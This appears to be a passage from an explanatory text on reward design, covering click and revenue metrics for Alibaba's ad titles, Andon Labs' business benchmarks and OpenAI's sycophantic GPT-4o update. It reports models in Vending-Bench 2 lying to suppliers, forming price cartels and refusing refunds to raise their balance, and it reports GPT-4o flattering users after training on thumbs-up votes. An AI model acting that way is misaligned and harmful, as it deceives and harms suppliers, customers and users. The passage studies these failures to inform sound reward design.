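Counting purchases treats a $5,000 order like a $50 one. Measuring revenue corrects this, but revenue is even noisier. Suppose that 99 of every 100 orders are for $50 and one is for $5,000, and that a better text brings in more orders without changing their size. The large orders provide about half of all revenue, so the result depends heavily on which text happens to get a few more of them. Detecting a 6.7% improvement in revenue would take about 25 times as many views as detecting the same improvement in purchases, or almost 450 million per version.

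The designer could count every order above $500 as $500. That would reduce the number of views required to about 29 million, but the program would ignore nine-tenths of the value of its largest orders. Taking logarithms of jury awards involves the same compromise.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of how well a text works. A text that runs in December may outsell one that runs in January because people are buying presents. Showing both texts over the same period, to people chosen at random, removes the effect of the season. Returns are harder to account for because the shop won't know about them for weeks. A text that sells $1,000 of shoes is worse than one that sells $900 if customers send back 30% of the first lot and 10% of the second.

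Some customers would also have bought without seeing the advertisement. Suppose 20 out of 100,000 people who see it buy something, and so do 18 out of 100,000 similar people who don't see it. The advertisement caused about two sales, but a reward that counts every buyer would be based on 20. This doesn't affect the comparison when a program only chooses between texts, because the 18 would buy whichever text they saw. But a program that also chooses the audience could earn a large reward by finding people who were about to buy anyway. To prevent this, the shop has to keep some people from seeing the advertisement and subtract their purchases, which makes the measurement noisier.

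### Product titles tested twice

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a program at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, that writes product titles for advertisements on a large shopping site. The researchers trained it on clicks and then measured revenue as well.

They first had an AI model write five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the style of successful ones. For two weeks, the site showed shoppers these and the human-written titles at random. Whenever a new title got a higher click rate than the human-written one, the two became a training pair, which produced 500,000 pairs in total.

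Many products had few views, which made the pairs unreliable. In an earlier experiment, a program trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With more than 500 views, accuracy rose to 57.6%.

To deal with this, Chen and colleagues ran a second, identical test alongside the first. They gave a pair of titles full weight in training if the same title won both times, and half weight otherwise. This is a test-retest check that uses crowds of shoppers instead of a single rater. It can't catch every chance result, since two equally good titles will finish in the same order in both tests about half the time. The researchers also gave more weight to pairs with larger differences in click rate, measured relative to the largest difference for that product.

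They tested the resulting programs on a million other products:

| Training | New title beat the human title | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a simple instruction | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| All pairs weighted equally | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| More weight if the order repeated | 58.5% | +3.8% |
| More weight for repeated order and larger differences | 60.2% | +4.8% |

The last row supports the idea that the size of a difference is useful once everything the two texts share has cancelled out. Compared with weighting all pairs equally, the two adjustments together added 1.3 points to the change in click rate, and about three-quarters of that came from size. Size accounted for only about two-fifths of the gain in the share of wins, as one would expect if the program had learned to put more weight on big gains.

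When Alibaba used the program across the whole site, the benefit was smaller. Clicks rose by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. On an advertising platform, this revenue normally means what the platform earns from advertisers, not what the shops sell. If advertisers pay for each click, more clicks raise it almost automatically. The increase is therefore only weak evidence about whether the new titles led to more purchases.

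### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Real sales can be a poor guide over a short period. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run businesses, used real money in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started five businesses, including one selling funeral programmes and another selling something related to Santa. Each business had $1,000 and opened on November 30, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

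All fifteen businesses lost money, and together they made twelve sales. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Anthropic's model made eleven of the twelve sales and lost an average of $203. Andon Labs used profit only to rank the models. Using it as a reward over these 77 hours would have trained them mainly to spend less, because a program that did nothing would have beaten all fifteen businesses.

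Businesses often lose money before they make any, so a longer test might have reversed the ranking. But longer tests provide fewer rewards to learn from, the same problem a tutor has with a final exam.

### Told to maximise the bank balance

Simulation makes it practical to base a reward on a whole year of results. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. The simulation keeps the accounts, so that balance is known exactly.

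Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares several models' earnings with their behavior. The earnings are average balances from runs without competitors, but some of the behavior comes from a separate version in which models ran rival vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
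| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most customers' refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but took part in no cartels |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made up the number. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it asked its supplier for a discount, was refused, and then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, which the competitor matched.

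That second lie lowered the model's costs, so it raised the balance just as honest bargaining would have. Refusing a refund also raises the balance, particularly near the end of the year, when few sales would be lost if the angry customer stopped buying.

The model that made the most money never lied, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. Turning down cartels also doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, because the balances come from runs without rivals to form a cartel with. Results vary a lot from run to run, and each average covers only about half a dozen runs.

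Andon Labs did not train the models on these balances, so the results don't show what such training would produce. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out that a model might behave differently in a live business. But if a training method used the balance as its reward, it would make a lie that raised the balance more likely next time, because the method would have no other information about the lie.

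A designer could subtract a penalty for lying. If a lie saves $200 and a checker catches half of all lies, the penalty must exceed $400 to make lying unprofitable on average. Tutors that give away answers need a similar penalty. But the checker has to recognise a lie, which takes the kind of judgment that the bank balance was supposed to replace.

### Thumbs up for flattery

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users give ChatGPT's replies are similar to clicks on an ad. They cost OpenAI almost nothing to collect, and users don't have to rate replies on a scale. In April 2025, OpenAI added these votes as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

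The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI believes that the votes contributed to the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and a new way of using the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

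Adding a reward can change which reply scores higher, even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the votes, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the votes have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply wins by 1.05 to 1.00. If they have a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.4 to 1.3. The order changes at a weight of about 0.67, which can't be found by counting votes.

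Collecting more votes would not have helped, because many users share the bias toward agreement. Timing probably made the problem worse, since people vote when they read a reply, before they find out what happens if they follow its advice. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But that test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the chatbot, so it could miss much of what the new reward missed. AdLlama's developers likewise used clicks for both training and testing. A test like this can confirm that training raised the measured quantity, but it can't show that the quantity was a bad target.

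The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had no number to offer but reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them specifically identified flattery. OpenAI chose the favourable data over these impressions and released the update. It has since said that it will block a release because of such impressions even when the measurements look good.
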